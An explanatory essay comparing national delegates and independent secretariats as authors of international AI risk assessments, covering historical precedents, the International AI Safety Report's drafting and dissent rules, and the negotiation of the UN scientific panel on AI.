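# Who should write shared scientific assessments of AI risk: national delegates or an international secretariat

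## Who writes, who appoints and who approves an international assessment

An international scientific assessment is a report that weighs existing research on a question so that governments can use it. Its writers judge the strength of published studies and set out where experts agree and where they don't. They do not run new experiments or test individual products or systems. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025) recounts how governments set up bodies to produce such assessments on nuclear radiation in 1955, climate change in 1988 and biodiversity in 2012. The United Nations now also has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which is tasked with reporting each year on the technology's risks, opportunities and impacts.

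Bodies of this kind support policy without prescribing it. The radiation committee, for example, evaluates the sources and effects of radiation and leaves safety standards to organisations such as the International Atomic Energy Agency. Velasco and colleagues think this separation helps preserve scientific credibility. But a statement about how dangerous something is can affect trade, investment and law even if it recommends nothing, so governments care a good deal about who writes it.

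### Four kinds of author

A national delegate is an expert sent by a government to speak for it, and the government can instruct or recall them. Delegates like this give technical advice under many environmental treaties. In *Political problems facing governments in using scientific advice*, Gottstein and Matz (2007) looked at the expert bodies under the conventions on biodiversity and climate change. (The climate convention's body is separate from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.) The members were government representatives with relevant expertise. Governments had no common rule for choosing them, and members were not necessarily expected to depart from their government's political line. Gottstein and Matz thought this arrangement lacked transparency and, potentially, quality and independence.

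A personal-capacity expert is a scientist who serves on a body as an individual and answers to no government or employer in that role. A government may nominate such an expert, and a nominee counts as a delegate only if the government can give them instructions afterwards.

An international civil servant works for an international organisation and may not take instructions from any government. An international body's secretariat is its permanent staff. Some secretariats write the text, while others that can look identical only book rooms, circulate papers and collect comments.

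A seconded expert is on loan from a government, which remains the employer and often pays the salary. Hammarskjöld (1961), in *The International Civil Servant in Law and in Fact*, a lecture he gave as Secretary-General of the United Nations, quoted a 1945 warning about staff who are "merely detached temporarily from national administrations and dependent upon them for their future". The worry is more about careers than orders, since someone who expects to return to a ministry in two years has reason to think about how a paragraph will read there, even if the ministry never contacts them. Hammarskjöld still wanted some seconded officials for short technical or diplomatic jobs, but he thought the strain would become serious once short-term officials made up more than about a third of the staff.

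### Six points at which a government can influence a report

An author's formal status is only one of the things that decide how independent a report is. Governments can influence the result at six points:

1. Appointment: who picks the authors, and who can remove them. A government may send its own person, offer names for others to choose from, or try to block somebody else's candidate.
2. Money: who pays, and whether they can stop. The radiation committee draws on the regular UN budget. The climate panel relies partly on voluntary contributions, which, according to Velasco and colleagues, may influence its priorities or timelines. The biodiversity platform lives off a trust fund and has to raise money constantly.
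3. Drafting: who holds the pen, and who settles the outline before anyone picks it up. Gottstein and Matz observe that government-appointed advisers are usually content to answer the questions put to them, and in many cases have no authority to answer any others.
4. Review: who comments on drafts, and whether the authors must respond. Authors can reject a comment if they give reasons, which makes review a much weaker power than a veto.
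5. Approval: who must agree before the report comes out. Some authors publish on their own authority. Under line-by-line approval, which the climate panel uses, government delegates must agree to every sentence of the summary for policymakers, the short version that governments read.
6. Access to data: who holds the evidence, and who can refuse to share it. In nuclear weapons and space technology, Gottstein and Matz note, virtually all the experts work for governments, so outsiders struggle to check them.

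Government influence over an assessment can vary from one stage to another, so knowing who writes it is not enough to judge how independent it is. Independent scientists may write every chapter, after which delegates negotiate the summary. Delegates may be the official members while a secretariat does the writing. Even authors who take instructions from nobody can produce a poor report if the state that has the evidence withholds it.

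### Credibility, legitimacy and relevance

*Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2003) gives the best-known reason to doubt that governments should stay out at all six points. It examined why some scientific advice changes decisions and other advice does not, and concluded that advice is more likely to have an effect when it has credibility, legitimacy and what the paper calls salience at the same time.

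*Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, a companion working paper by Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), defines the three terms. Credibility is how far readers believe that the findings meet scientific standards and follow from the evidence. Legitimacy is how far the people concerned regard the process as unbiased, fair and respectful of their interests and circumstances. Salience means that the information is relevant to a choice somebody faces and arrives in time. All three are judgements by an audience, so a report that one government finds credible can be doubted by another.

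Most readers cannot check the science themselves, so they judge an assessment's credibility by who took part, which organisation stands behind it, and whether its conclusions seem to have been determined by evidence or by interests. Authorship therefore matters even when different authors would have written the same text.

Cash and colleagues argue that each quality has a threshold, and that a report can fail if it falls below any one of them. The Global Biodiversity Assessment addressed questions that held little interest for its main audience, the governments in the biodiversity treaty, and they largely ignored it. In its early years, the climate panel worked hard to establish credibility through peer review and careful vetting of participants, but developing countries then began to object that the process included too few of their scientists and too little of their perspective.

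Raising one quality can lower another. If governments help to frame a report, it is more likely to address real decisions and they are more likely to accept the outcome as fair, but readers may suspect that politics has tainted the science. If the organisers keep out officials, sceptics and unconventional experts to protect credibility, those left out have grounds to call the process unfair. However, adding scientists from regions that an assessment had overlooked can improve all three qualities together by bringing in missing knowledge, better questions and a wider sense of ownership. The 2002 paper acknowledges that it offers no formula for balancing the three.

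One of their cases suggests that users can have a strong say over an assessment's questions without having one over its answers. In southwest Nebraska, farmers and state water managers chose the questions for a computer model of a shrinking aquifer. Scientists built the model under peer review, and two local officials who answered to both sides acted as intermediaries. Several water districts in Texas lacked such connections. By the late 1990s they saw a need to limit pumping, but had no credible model to persuade their constituents. It is uncertain how far this carries over to AI. The original case studies dealt with water, El Niño forecasts, crop research and fisheries, and Nebraskan farmers who share an aquifer are much easier to bring together than states competing over a technology.

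### The League, the United Nations and the "neutral man"

Governments argued about whether to use national delegates or an international secretariat long before the question arose for scientific reports. When the victors of the First World War founded the League of Nations, they offered the post of Secretary-General to Sir Maurice Hankey, who drew up the first plan for its staff. He proposed nine national secretaries, each with a staff from his own country, who would take turns serving the League's Council under the Secretary-General's supervision. This was the usual arrangement at the time, as pre-war international bureaux had relied on officials temporarily lent by member governments.

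Sir Eric Drummond, the first Secretary-General of the League of Nations, built a single international staff, although the League's founding treaty did not require one. A report by Arthur Balfour, the British member of the Council, supplied the principle that members of the secretariat, once appointed, "are no longer the servants of the country of ...". The League's regulations then barred staff from seeking or receiving instructions from any government. Their job was limited to collecting the documents and preparing the ground for decisions "without suggesting what these decisions should be". A modern secretariat that organises an assessment but leaves the writing to others is close to this model, though it would go well beyond it by drafting the findings.

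The UN Charter of 1945 adopted the League's rule. Article 100 bars staff from seeking or receiving instructions from governments and obliges governments to respect the staff's independence. Article 101 puts efficiency, competence and integrity first in hiring, with as wide a geographical spread as possible. China, the United Kingdom, the United States and the Soviet Union jointly proposed the independence clause. In London soon afterwards, one member suggested requiring each government's consent before the UN hired its nationals, so that governments would have confidence in the staff. A large majority rejected the idea because it would let governments put indirect pressure on the Secretary-General.

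Governments on more than one side still put pressure on the UN Secretariat. In 1952 and 1953, American authorities publicly investigated the loyalty of US citizens on the UN staff. The Secretary-General at the time accepted information from governments but would not dismiss anyone on a government's mere suspicion, or on evidence it declined to show him, because that would amount to taking instructions. According to Hammarskjöld, the United States eventually recognised this principle in its own procedures. Most of the history above also relies on his lecture, and he was not a disinterested source, since his own office was under attack when he gave it.

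The attack came from Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader. In July 1960 the UN had sent troops to the newly independent Congo, and Khrushchev accused Hammarskjöld of using them to help the colonial powers. He also made a more general argument in his speech to the General Assembly on 3 October 1960, recorded in the United Nations' *882nd Plenary Meeting* (1960). He said a better Secretary-General would not solve the problem, because no one person could impartially represent the Western, socialist and neutral states. Each group, he argued, had its own code of ethics, so nobody could rely on one man's conscience. He granted that the West would have no faith in a Secretary-General from a socialist country either. He proposed an executive of three people, one for each group, which the press called a "troika".

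Critics said that three heads would paralyse the organisation. Khrushchev answered that the three would have to find decisions that took account of every group, and that one-sided decisions were unrealistic anyway because the states behind them were no longer strong enough to impose them. In the terms of Cash and colleagues, he was putting legitimacy ahead of almost everything else. His argument has some relevance to scientific reports too, since a finding that a major power rejects may change little in that country, however sound it is.

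The American columnist Walter Lippmann reported Khrushchev as saying that "while there are neutral countries, there are no neutral men". Hammarskjöld replied at Oxford on 30 May 1961. He conceded that international officials have sympathies and ideals like anyone else, but said they must be aware of these sympathies and keep them from influencing official acts, as every judge must. He argued that an official who respects law and truth may well come into conflict with some government, and that such a conflict is a sign of neutrality.

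The comparison with judges is good but incomplete. Judges publish reasons and face appeals, whereas Hammarskjöld's final test was whether the official "knows himself to be free" from personal influences, which no outsider can apply. He did describe some external supports. He consulted national missions in private and set up advisory committees of government representatives, including one on the Congo, to guide his judgement while he kept the responsibility. Assessment writers have a further advantage over a Secretary-General who commands troops, because if they cite their evidence, readers can examine it.

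Hammarskjöld died in an air crash on 18 September 1961. Within two weeks, Moscow proposed a single acting head who would work with three deputies, none with a veto, according to an Associated Press story headlined *Soviet ‘Troika’ Plan Dropped*.

### An invented example: one warning, five governments

In an invented example, five delegations must settle the wording of one sentence about the risk that AI systems will help people carry out cyberattacks. The sentence can have any strength from 0 (no warning) to 10 (alarm). One delegation will accept any strength up to 9, and the others will accept any up to 8, 7, 6 and 3.

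| How the wording is settled | Strength of the warning | Delegations that object |
|---|---|---|
| All five must agree | 3 | None |
| Four of the five must agree | 6 | The one with a limit of 3 |
| Staff write the middle view | 7 | Those with limits of 6 and 3 |

Under unanimity, the lowest limit sets the warning. If the most reluctant delegation bluffs and claims a limit of 1 instead of 3, the warning falls to 1. Without the bluff, the warning stays at 3 even if the other four delegations become willing to accept a 10. A warning set at the middle view is much harder to manipulate, and the same bluff leaves it at 7.

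But if the staff write 7, the state with a limit of 6 may object but accept it, while the state with a limit of 3 may disown the report, stop paying for the next one or refuse to share data. If many of the companies that build AI systems are based in that state, a warning of 7 that it rejects could achieve less than a warning of 3 that it has signed.

The limits measure what governments will put their names to, and none of these numbers shows which sentence is true. The most reluctant government is sometimes right. Suppose a careful reading of the evidence supports a 4, and five staff members, with no delegates in the room, each write down an estimate. They trained in the same few departments and read the same literature, and they overrate the risk by three points on average, with estimates of 6, 7, 7, 7 and 8. The middle estimate is again 7. Pooling estimates helps when people err in different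 directions, but here they all err in the same direction, and their close agreement makes the 7 look more reliable than it is. The delegation that would go no higher than 3, whatever its motives, was closer to the evidence than anyone on the staff.

Hammarskjöld's self-scrutiny would probably not catch this error. Officials can watch for a sympathy they know they have, but it is much harder to notice an assumption that every colleague shares. The risk is real. Velasco and colleagues write that perspectives from the Global North dominated early bodies such as the radiation committee. One remedy is wider recruitment. Another is a second group of scientists who start from different assumptions. Gottstein and Matz mention such a group as a check on experts in government employment, and it would also work for an international staff. National delegates can also correct the error without a veto.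 A review comment that the drafters must answer in public would force the staff to defend their 7, although a government that can only comment has less reason to regard the result as its own.

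## The International AI Safety Report: independent authors hosted by one government

The International AI Safety Report began at a summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. With the support of 28 countries and the European Union, the UK commissioned a review of the science on advanced AI and asked Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and Turing Award winner, to chair it. Each edition covers the capabilities of general-purpose AI systems (those that can do many different tasks, such as chatbots), the risks they pose and the existing methods for reducing those risks. The report relies on existing research and makes no policy recommendations.

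When the UK government announced the project's guiding principles in early 2024, it said that best practice at bodies such as the climate panel had inspired them. But no government has to approve the AI report before it comes out, even though government approval is the climate panel's best-known feature.

### Who may change a draft

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out rules on organisation and procedure for only the interim report and the first full edition. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe much the same process for the latest edition in *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

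The chair decides what the report will cover, after hearing from an advisory panel of government nominees, and appoints the writers and a separate group of senior advisers. The secretariat can suggest writers, but the chair makes the final choice. The writing group had 16 people for the interim report of May 2024 and 33 for the 2026 edition, including two lead writers and three chapter leads.

For the 2026 edition, outside specialists read early drafts of the parts in their fields. The team then sent a full draft to the government nominees, the senior advisers, and reviewers from companies and civil society organisations.

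Suppose this draft says AI systems give criminals "substantial" help with cyberattacks, and one government's nominee finds the word too strong. The nominee can object in writing or at a panel meeting, and the rules require at least two meetings per report. The secretariat collects the panel's comments and coordinates the edits. The writers may choose a milder word or keep the original. If the nominee still objects, the chair and the secretariat look for wording the whole panel can accept, and if they can't find any, the chair decides. The panel then sees a near-final version. The nominee can have the objection printed in a footnote or an appendix, but the rules give the nominee no way to remove the word.

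The chair doesn't have to publish the panel's comments or explain why he rejected any. Bengio and colleagues say only that the team considers feedback and incorporates it "where appropriate". A nominee who wants the public to know about a rejected comment therefore has to ask for a formal dissent, which is a bigger diplomatic step than submitting a comment.

The nominees are hard to classify as either delegates or experts serving in a personal capacity. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* panel list of July 2025 has 30 countries, two of which had not yet named anyone. About half of the other 28 had nominated someone from a ministry or another official body. The American nominee was a lawyer in the Commerce Department, Brazil's was a professor, and Japan's was the chief technology officer of Sony. The rules do not specify whether a government may instruct its nominee, but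 they let governments decide who sits on the panel. According to the British list, members will also promote the findings at home. The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) page calls Australia's member, a research director at the national science agency, its "representative".

### Three editions and two updates

| Edition | Contributors | Who nominated the panel | Time taken | Separate section for dissents |
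|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report, May 2024 | 75 | 30 countries, the EU and the UN | Six months from the summit | Yes, with two notes from Ireland's member |
| First full edition, January 2025 | 96 | 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD | Eight more months | No |
| Second full edition, February 2026 | More than 100 | 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD | About a year | No |

The OECD (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development) is a group of mostly rich countries. The two full editions have no dissents section, but the rules also allow dissents in footnotes, so this doesn't prove that everyone agreed.

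These are short production times for documents of this size (the 2026 edition has 220 pages). A full cycle at the climate panel takes five to seven years. The early deadlines came from diplomacy as much as from science, since the interim report had to be ready for a summit in Seoul and the first full edition for one in Paris. In a note at the end of the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)*, Bengio (2024) admitted that the short time had left many important issues unaddressed or only briefly covered.

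The first full edition was out of date when it appeared. The writers stopped work on 5 December 2024, and before publication OpenAI released early test results for a model called o3, which did much better than earlier models on several of the hardest tests of programming and reasoning. Bengio (2025) addressed this in a chair's note of about two pages in the *International AI Safety Report*. He told readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the risk assessments were written, and acknowledged that o3 had made a breakthrough on a test that he and many other experts had recently thought out of reach.

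The note is probably the best example of what the design does well. One person had the authority to add it, and he did so within weeks. If governments had needed to approve each sentence, they would have had to either reconvene over a model that nobody outside OpenAI could yet examine properly or publish without mentioning it.

The team later made such additions routine. In October, Bengio (2025) explained in *International AI Safety Report 2025: First Key Update* that significant changes could happen within months or even weeks, too fast for a yearly publication. That update covered new capabilities and what they meant for risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. A month later, *International AI Safety Report 2025: Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025) covered safeguards and risk management.

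### How the report records disagreement

Disagreement among scientists goes in the main text. Under the rules, the writers must state where experts agree and explain where and why they don't. On the pace of progress, for instance, the interim report says that some experts consider a slowdown by far the most likely outcome, while others think extremely rapid progress is possible or likely.

When a panel member disagrees with the chair, the report records it in a note giving the member's name and country. The interim report has two such notes, both from Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, the state's research funder. In one, he called the general tone "excessively negative". He granted that the report describes the future of AI as open, but thought its language could suggest that the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, and that policymakers might then take less notice of it. In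 the other, he asked future editions to assess how generative AI affects information, education and democracy, and to cover regulatory as well as technical remedies. He also asked them to discuss human rights assessments done before companies build and release AI systems, and called the lack of such discussion a significant omission.

It is hard to say whether Seoighe was right about the tone. Bengio and colleagues found in 2026 that real-world evidence for several of the risks was growing, which counts somewhat against him, but their team worked under the same chair. His complaint was also partly about how officials would react to the language, and later evidence about AI systems can't settle that.

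Seoighe's request about human rights did not change the scope of the 2026 edition. After what Bengio describes as extensive consultation, the team narrowed it to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. They dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, all of which the 2025 edition had covered, and left broader concerns, including human rights, to other assessments such as the one by the UN's scientific panel on AI. There are good practical reasons for dividing the work this way. But every reader could see Seoighe's view and Bengio still decided what to cover, which shows how little a recorded dissent commits the chair to.

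Seoighe was the only one of 32 panel members to use the dissents section in 2024. The others may have agreed with the text, been content with the changes they had won, or seen little point in publicly objecting to a document that didn't bind them. An approval procedure would have shown which, because it forces every government to take a position.

### The United States leaves the list

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists nominees from 29 countries and three international organisations (the EU, the OECD and the UN). Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's (2026) abstract for the report gives the same numbers. Elsewhere in the report, Bengio and colleagues refer to nominees from "over 30 countries and international organisations", which many readers will take to mean more than 30 countries.

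China, India, France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and 23 other countries are on the list, but the United States is not. The January 2025 edition listed a US nominee from the Commerce Department, and the British panel list still included a different official from that department in July 2025. When the new edition came out, Bengio told journalists that the US had commented on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. The Commerce Department did not respond when a reporter asked why. The US had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization the month before the new edition came out, so it may have been withdrawing from international projects in general, whatever it thought of this text.

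The report has no signing procedure. Under the 2024 rules, governments nominate people and the nominees comment, so declining to "sign" seems to have meant keeping the country's name off the list of participants. It is also unclear how much the other 29 governments committed to. A press release from the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), describes the report as "backed by" the advisory panel. The report itself states that the panel "provided technical feedback only", and a disclaimer adds that the text does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it. A country on the list has therefore taken part in the review and let its name appear, but it has not endorsed the findings.

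The American decision did not stop publication. If publication had required unanimity, the US could have demanded changes in return for its agreement. There is also no sign that the text lost American expertise. Writers from Stanford, Harvard, Princeton and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worked on it, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the 18 companies that reviewed it. The final version may reflect some of the US government's comments on earlier versions, but outsiders can't tell because there is no public record of those comments.

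The effect on the report's standing was greater. *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025), an Opinio Juris commentary, described the 2025 edition as supported by a panel that included the UK, China and the US. The 2026 edition lacked the support of the US, which is home to most of the leading AI developers, and US officials can now say that the report has nothing to do with them. However, China and India stayed. India also hosted the summit where governments were to discuss the findings, and its technology minister wrote one of the forewords. The two countries' involvement makes it hard to dismiss the 2026 edition as a document of the Western powers.

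### What the British government controls

The secretariat sits in the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that also tests AI models. Some of its staff come from Mila, a Montréal research institute with which Bengio has long been associated. The January 2025 edition lists eight people from the British institute and two from Mila, and the 2026 edition lists nine and five. The British staff work for one national government and handle comments from about 30 others. They also handle comments from the UK's own nominee, who in 2025 was the chief scientific adviser in the government department that runs the institute.

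Britain also chose the chair, which may matter more than anything the secretariat does, because the chair chooses the writers and settles the wording. Bengio was already well known for his warnings about AI. Britain commissioned him, though he has described his appointment as part of an international mandate from the countries at Bletchley Park, which fairly describes the project.

Sources differ on who made the rules. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024), which grew out of a workshop of AI and international relations experts, says the UK "unilaterally established" them. The UK government (2025) says the chair and the advisory panel agreed them. Both can be true if British officials wrote the rules and the panel accepted them. The government announced the panel and the rules together, which suggests the panel had little chance to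 shape the rules first.

The reports' front matter doesn't include a budget or identify who pays the chair and writers, though Bengio thanks the British government for "outstanding operational support". If the UK withdrew its staff, the project would at least have to pause to find replacements. This gives the government some leverage, even if it never mentions withdrawing them.

In the forewords to the interim report and the first full edition, Bengio wrote that it was important to him that the UK had agreed to "complete independence" for the scientists. All three editions say that the writers, under his leadership, jointly had full discretion over the content. The rules are more hierarchical than that, since the chair alone makes the final decision on wording. Bengio and the other writers also have an interest in being believed. But the rules support their claim of independence from the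 government, because they give no British official the power to change the text over the chair's objection. The contributors who put their names to the claim also include well-known academics with reputations to lose.

Outright interference by the host therefore looks unlikely, and none of the sources discussed here allege it. Subtler influence is harder to rule out, because the secretariat must advise the chair on making the report suitable for policymakers, and that advice can affect what the summary includes and how strongly it is worded. Between the two full editions, the host changed its name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute, and the report dropped bias and privacy. Bengio explains that the narrower scope suits a field with high uncertainty and complements the UN's work. This explanation is reasonable and may well be complete, but readers have no way to check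 whether the two changes were connected.

The perception problem has already appeared in friendly coverage. Ali's *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*, an article about Princeton researchers who contributed to the 2025 edition, opens by calling the report a "U.K. government report". The mistake is understandable, because the report is Crown copyright, has a British departmental series number and gives a British government email address for enquiries.

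### Depth, and the limits of the chair's circle

British hosting is one possible source of bias. Another is that one person picks all the writers, so they may share blind spots. Almost all of the 2026 edition's 33 writers work in North America or Europe. One exception is Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation.

The wider group is more varied. The senior advisers include two scientists from Tsinghua University in Beijing and others from Brazil and Chile. Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser, and Sayash Kapoor, a writer, are both known for doubting forecasts of AI catastrophe. Bengio tries to keep his own opinions separate from the report. In an interview for Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, he argued for an international agreement as an AI researcher, not as chair. Still, the sceptics and the advisers from outside the West can only offer him arguments, and he decides which to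 accept.

Pouget and colleagues considered the interim report the most significant step so far towards a global understanding of the risks from advanced AI. They had four main criticisms:

- The report covered only advanced, general-purpose systems and left out tools such as facial recognition that were already affecting people.
- It dealt with risks, although many governments care at least as much about benefits.
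- The few dozen countries involved were mostly rich ones.
- The writers used only published sources, and had no way to take in classified or company data or the views of the public.

Kwan Yee Ng was a co-author of that paper too, so some of this criticism came from people close to the project.

The lack of company data limits the report's technical depth more than the host's nationality does. AI companies don't publish everything they know about their own systems. Bengio excluded private companies from the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest. He then invited them to submit evidence, on the grounds that they were driving most of the progress, and the two full editions list companies as reviewers. Company staff can now correct errors about their products, but the companies still choose what to disclose. An international secretariat would face the same obstacle unless governments gave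 it a right to see the data.

### The search for a permanent home

In January 2025 the UK government said it had agreed with the participating countries to provide the report's secretariat until they chose a suitable long-term international home, with Bengio as chair for the rest of that year. DSIT, the British technology department, added that talks under the UN's Global Digital Compact and in the network of national AI safety institutes would inform the choice.

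Pouget and colleagues had looked at three candidates to take on the report the previous summer. The network of AI safety institutes was the obvious successor, but its own future was uncertain. The OECD had a strong record with similar work but a rather exclusive membership. The International Science Council, a body of scientific organisations, was less politically contentious but had weaker funding. None of the three combined broad membership, secure funding and independence from governments. The UN could also have taken on the report, but Pouget and colleagues preferred to keep a fast, scientist-led report separate from a slower UN one in which governments took part. Bengio now has a role in both efforts, since he also co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, as Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) notes.

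In February 2026, more than a year after the promise of a permanent home, the British institute still hosted the secretariat. The forewords to the 2026 edition and its account of how the team worked do not name a new host or give a date for a third edition.

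## The United Nations panel on AI: how its rules and members were chosen

The British-hosted report had a chair and rules within months because one government could arrange both. At the United Nations, the member states had to negotiate the rules. In September 2024, they agreed in the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on technology, to create an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. They did not say who would sit on it, who would choose the members or what governments could do to its reports. After more than seven months of talks, the General Assembly dealt with those questions in resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025. It appointed the first 40 members in February 2026.

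The panel's members are experts who serve in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes them and the General Assembly appoints them, but no government has to approve what they write. Outside experts had recommended a larger role for governments.

### Proposals from outside the negotiations

Pouget and colleagues argued in 2024 that no single process could do everything governments wanted. A report that every region accepts is slow to produce because it has to cover many subjects and consult many governments. Keeping up with AI companies requires a small group of scientists who can work quickly and use sources that have not been peer-reviewed. Pouget and colleagues therefore wanted the UN to spend several years on a broad report with governments, roughly as the climate panel does, while independent academics under a different host wrote a narrower one every year.

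They thought the negotiations over the UN report would be valuable in themselves, because officials would build relationships and meet again in other talks about AI. They advised against a purely technical, scientist-led UN report because it might dilute the material on risks and waste the UN's main asset, which is that nearly every government belongs to it.

Pouget and colleagues admitted that the climate panel might be too ambitious a model, since similar bodies have had less success and the climate panel itself has become more politicised. Having two reports also creates a problem if they disagree. Tight coordination could delay the independent report or pressure its authors to bring their findings into line, while loose coordination could let a government quote whichever report suited it.

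Oxford's AI Governance Initiative proposed a single body to do both jobs. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) places a council of 40 states, elected by the General Assembly, above a committee of 15 to 20 experts. (Robert Trager had also co-written the two-report proposal.) The experts could not have current ties to industry or government. They would oversee four working groups and write a yearly report, which the council would have to approve.

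Any state on the council could add a footnote of dissent, but changing the experts' wording would require the support of two-thirds of the council, or 27 states if all 40 voted. One reluctant government could therefore not weaken a warning on its own, as it can when everyone must agree on the text. The working groups would publish their drafts before the council voted on the yearly report, so readers might notice what the states had changed.

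The two-thirds rule protects the text much less against a large bloc. The Group of 77, which negotiates for 134 developing countries, contains about 69% of the UN's members. If the council matched that share, the bloc would hold about 28 of the 40 seats, one more than it would need to rewrite a finding. The bloc would probably seldom vote as one on a technical point. The whole report would also need two-thirds approval, so 14 states could block it. Morse and colleagues cite as one model the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which approves safety standards, but voting suits standards better than findings because states choose standards.

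Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues had suggested in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) that an international commission on advanced AI should have a buffer between its experts and the member states. Scientists need governments to take their findings seriously, but direct contact with them exposes scientists to pressure, which a buffer might reduce somewhat. However, somebody has to appoint the people in the buffer, and UN negotiators ran into this problem when they considered a buffer of their own.

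### From the first draft to the resolution

Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations. After the first consultations, the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025) described a panel of independent experts chosen on merit, with a selection committee overseeing open nominations. Later drafts changed these arrangements considerably.

| Version (2025) | Who would choose the members | How the Assembly would follow the work | Who would provide the secretariat |
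|---|---|---|---|
| 19 March | The Secretary-General appoints 20 experts, and the Assembly elects 40 advisers | No regular session specified | UN system, including three named bodies |
| 15 May | A committee of 20 appoints 40 members | A new "Plenary on AI" meets twice a year | The same three bodies named |
| 4 June | The Secretary-General proposes 40 members, and the Assembly appoints them | One session a year | UN system, with no body named |
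| 24 June, 17 July and the final resolution | As on 4 June | Up to two sessions a year | UN system, including its working group on AI |

The three named bodies were the UN Secretariat's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET), the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO, the UN's organisation for education, science and culture.

In the March draft, governments would have elected the 40 advisers, with the same number of seats for each regional group, but the advisers would have served in a personal capacity. The expert committee would have controlled the panel's output, but it could have assigned advisers to the working groups that prepared assessments, so people elected by governments could have helped with the text. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025) welcomed the personal-capacity rule in its comments on this draft. It also asked for scientists from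 companies on the panel and a clear statement that the panel would not do new research. The final resolution does limit the panel to "synthesizing and analysing existing research".

The May draft contained something close to the buffer that Ho and colleagues wanted. According to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, a summary by a civil society project that followed the talks, an Independent Appointment Committee would have chosen all 40 members of the panel. Member states would have nominated ten of the committee's 20 members, and the Secretary-General would have appointed the other ten. The states' nominees would have needed election by the Plenary on AI, a new offshoot of the General Assembly that would also have discussed the panel's work and given it input. Governments would therefore not have chosen the scientists directly, but they would have had a large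 say in who sat on the committee that did.

A new draft on 4 June dropped both the committee and the plenary. It was titled *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning*, as were the United Nations' later versions. In the United Nations' accompanying *Letter from the Co-Facilitators* (2025), the Costa Rican and Spanish ambassadors said they had combined member states' edits with "bridging proposals" on the points of disagreement. The new draft contained much less about procedure. Under it, the Secretary-General would run an open call and recommend a "closed list" of 40 names to the Assembly.

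The later changes mostly concerned who could be on that list:

- Nominations: the 4 June draft told the Secretary-General to give "due consideration" to nominations from member states and others. The 17 July draft dropped this, and the final resolution restored it for member states.
- Nationality and affiliation: the 4 June draft had no limit. The United Nations draft of 24 June allowed no more than two members of the same nationality and barred UN employees. The United Nations draft of 17 July replaced nationality with affiliation, meaning the organisation a person belongs to. The final text applies the limit of two to both.
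- Conflicts of interest: the March draft obliged candidates to disclose them, the 4 June draft only encouraged it, and every later version made it compulsory again. Members must also keep their disclosures up to date after appointment.

The diplomats hoped to finish in July. The United Nations' *Letter from the Co-Facilitators* (2025) of 17 July put that day's draft under a silence procedure, meaning it would pass unless a government objected by 1 p.m. the next day. But *AI governance cooperation* (2025), a blog's list of the negotiating documents, shows another revision on 1 August, so at least one government had probably objected. The limit on nationality and the reference to states' nominations returned between the July draft and the final resolution, which suggests that some governments cared about them. Those governments may have cared more about another change, which replaced the July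 draft's call for negotiations on a declaration about AI governance with a request only for consultations on "common understandings".

### What the resolution lets governments do

UN General Assembly resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), gives governments no vote on the panel's reports. The panel publishes one summary report a year and can also publish shorter briefs on particular themes. Its co-chairs update the Assembly up to twice a year and "hear views". Governments can use these sessions to complain about a finding or ask for more work on a subject, but the resolution does not require the panel to act in response.

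Governments did settle some questions of content in advance. The resolution limits the panel to non-military uses of AI. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* noted that this restriction first appeared clearly in the 24 June draft. When a reporter later asked Secretary-General António Guterres about AI in war zones, he said he hoped the panel would clarify how armed forces were using the technology, which the resolution gives it no mandate to do.

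Governments can also change the rules. The Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms of reference in its 82nd session, which starts in September 2027, before the first members' terms end in February 2029. A panel that annoyed enough governments could therefore lose some of its freedom while its first members were still serving.

The conflict-of-interest rule requires candidates to declare anything that might affect their impartiality, but the resolution doesn't specify which interests would disqualify them, and it doesn't require the UN to publish the declarations. Morse and colleagues would have excluded anyone who currently worked for a government or a company, or who earned significant money from consulting for one.

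### Developing countries and the Global North

Tony Oweke negotiated on AI at the UN for the bloc of 134 developing countries before he joined the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he recalls that the bloc wanted a "tenuous link" through which governments could give the panel administrative and governance guidance, and more say for governments in nominating experts. He writes that the Global North "fervently opposed any channel for potential government influence".

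The drafts fit his account fairly well. The May version had a formal link to governments and gave them a strong role in appointments, but both provisions were gone three weeks later. Developing countries got some of what they wanted. The final resolution mentions nominations from member states and asks the Secretary-General to consider candidates from countries at different levels of technological development. However, the drafts don't show which government asked for which change, and Oweke was on one side of the argument.

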